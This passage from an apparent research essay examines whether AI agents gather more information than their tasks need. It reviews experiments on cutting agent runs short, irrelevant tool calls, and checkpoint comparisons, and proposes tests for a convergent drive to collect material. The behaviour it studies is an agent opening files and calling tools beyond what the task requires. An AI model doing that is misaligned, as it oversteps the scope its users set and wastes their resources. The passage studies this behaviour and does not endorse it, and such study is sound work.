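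Choi and colleagues' training experiment avoids some of this hindsight. They cut the agents' own runs at the golden step, added a short message explaining why the evidence was sufficient, and trained the agents on these shortened runs. On new questions, Qwen3-8B then made 12.2 tool calls instead of 18.1 and scored 30.8 out of 50 instead of 30.9. It had to choose when to stop without access to the reference answer, so this is good evidence that about a third of its original calls were avoidable. Ministral-3-8B made 12 percent fewer calls and scored one point lower.

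Other results show that part of the apparent excess was useful. In one condition, GPT-6 Luna checked the evidence after every step and prompted the agent to answer as soon as the evidence seemed sufficient. This halved the number of calls made by a version of Qwen3-8B trained on a stronger model's runs, but lowered its score from 37.1 to 34.5. Evidence that a strong model rated as sufficient was therefore not always enough for the agent to write its best answer. Training Ministral on runs cut off halfway, regardless of what they contained by then, lowered its score from 35.8 to 29.7.

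The agent's own messages may help separate these cases. One agent was asked how the testing tool tox finds the right version of Python. After 11 calls, it wrote that it understood the system well and would also check some helper scripts. It made 18 more calls, reached the step limit and scored 32. An agent trained to stop answered after the same 11 calls and scored 41. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

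In a stronger test, the experimenter would truthfully tell the agent that it had everything it needed and give it an easy way to check its answer. If the agent then stopped reading, uncertainty or the need to check its answer would be a good explanation for its earlier reading. If it kept opening files it had no reason to think relevant, that would be evidence that it gathers context out of habit.

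### Reads that cannot help

Material irrelevant to the task seems to offer the clearest test, but only if the agent can tell it is irrelevant before opening it. The decoy files in RepoMirage never run, but an agent can't know this until it has looked at them. A folder labeled as another team's holiday photos would work better.

Zeng and colleagues report results from a standard benchmark close to this design. Each model receives a request and descriptions of tools, none of which can help. The correct response is to explain this or to reply without calling a tool. Leading models did so in 80.2 percent of cases and open models in 62.5 percent, so the two groups made irrelevant calls in about 20 and 38 percent of cases.

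A model may make such a call because it misunderstands what the tool does or assumes that the user expects a call, so these errors don't show that it is trying to gather information. Researchers could test for that motive by offering two kinds of irrelevant material, one useful for many other tasks and one useful for none. An agent that misjudges relevance should open both about equally often. If it opened the generally useful kind much more often, convergent goals would be a better explanation. The prompt would have to avoid suggesting that either kind is part of the task.

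### Checkpoints compared at equal success

Only comparing a model at different points in training can show directly whether training increases gathering. The test would run several checkpoints (saved versions) of one model in the same scaffold, on unfamiliar tasks that all of them solve nearly every time. If later checkpoints read more on these tasks, training has added reading that success didn't require. If they read less, the model's growing skill has reduced its reading by more than any such tendency has increased it. The checkpoints need to be equally successful on the tasks because a model that has learned to solve harder tasks may have good reason to read more on average.

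Agents can succeed with quite different amounts of reading. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* compares 60 pairs of agents that used the same scaffold and had resolve rates within one percentage point. In every pair, the agents clearly differed in at least one of three measures: total actions, share of exploration, and number of test runs. But the two agents in a pair may have solved different tasks, so this comparison is less exact than one using checkpoints would be.

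The average number of actions per task does not rise steadily across successive releases. On the same 110 tasks in a generic scaffold, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, while Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 averaged 47.2, 42.8, 33.2 and 47.6. But releases differ in much more than the amount of training, and an agent can read more while taking fewer actions if each action displays more code.

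The small search model that Tang and colleagues trained is closer to the test, because its redundant searches became more common during training that rewarded only its answers. Zeng and colleagues report a similar pattern for tool use in mathematics, with tool calls rising by as much as 65 percent during training. The size of that rise is uncertain, because they also give 65 percent for a comparison between different models. Four models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls on easy problems, compared with 0.86 for six general open models. The four ranged from 0.21 to 3.09, so reinforcement learning evidently doesn't always lead to heavy tool use.

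Zeng and colleagues then changed the reward to favor efficient tool use as well as correct answers. Tool calls fell by 66.7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7 percent for a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. Most of the calls had therefore been avoidable and had persisted under a reward that didn't count them. The result doesn't show whether the original training had created a general habit of making unnecessary calls or just never discouraged them. Testing models trained with each reward on an unfamiliar kind of task, such as fixing code, would help to answer that, because a general habit should carry over, unlike a routine specific to mathematics.

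Imitation can also increase reading without improving scores. When Choi and colleagues trained Ministral-3-8B on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, its tool calls on one set of questions rose from 14.7 to 23.7, while its score went from 35.8 to 35.1 out of 100. On a second set, the calls rose by a similar amount but the score improved from 46.3 to 51.8, so the extra reading may have helped there. The trained model also reached the step limit on about 40 percent of questions and sometimes failed to give a valid answer, which lowered its scores. Since a model can evidently learn to read heavily by copying another, a study of reinforcement learning should measure how much each model reads before that stage begins.
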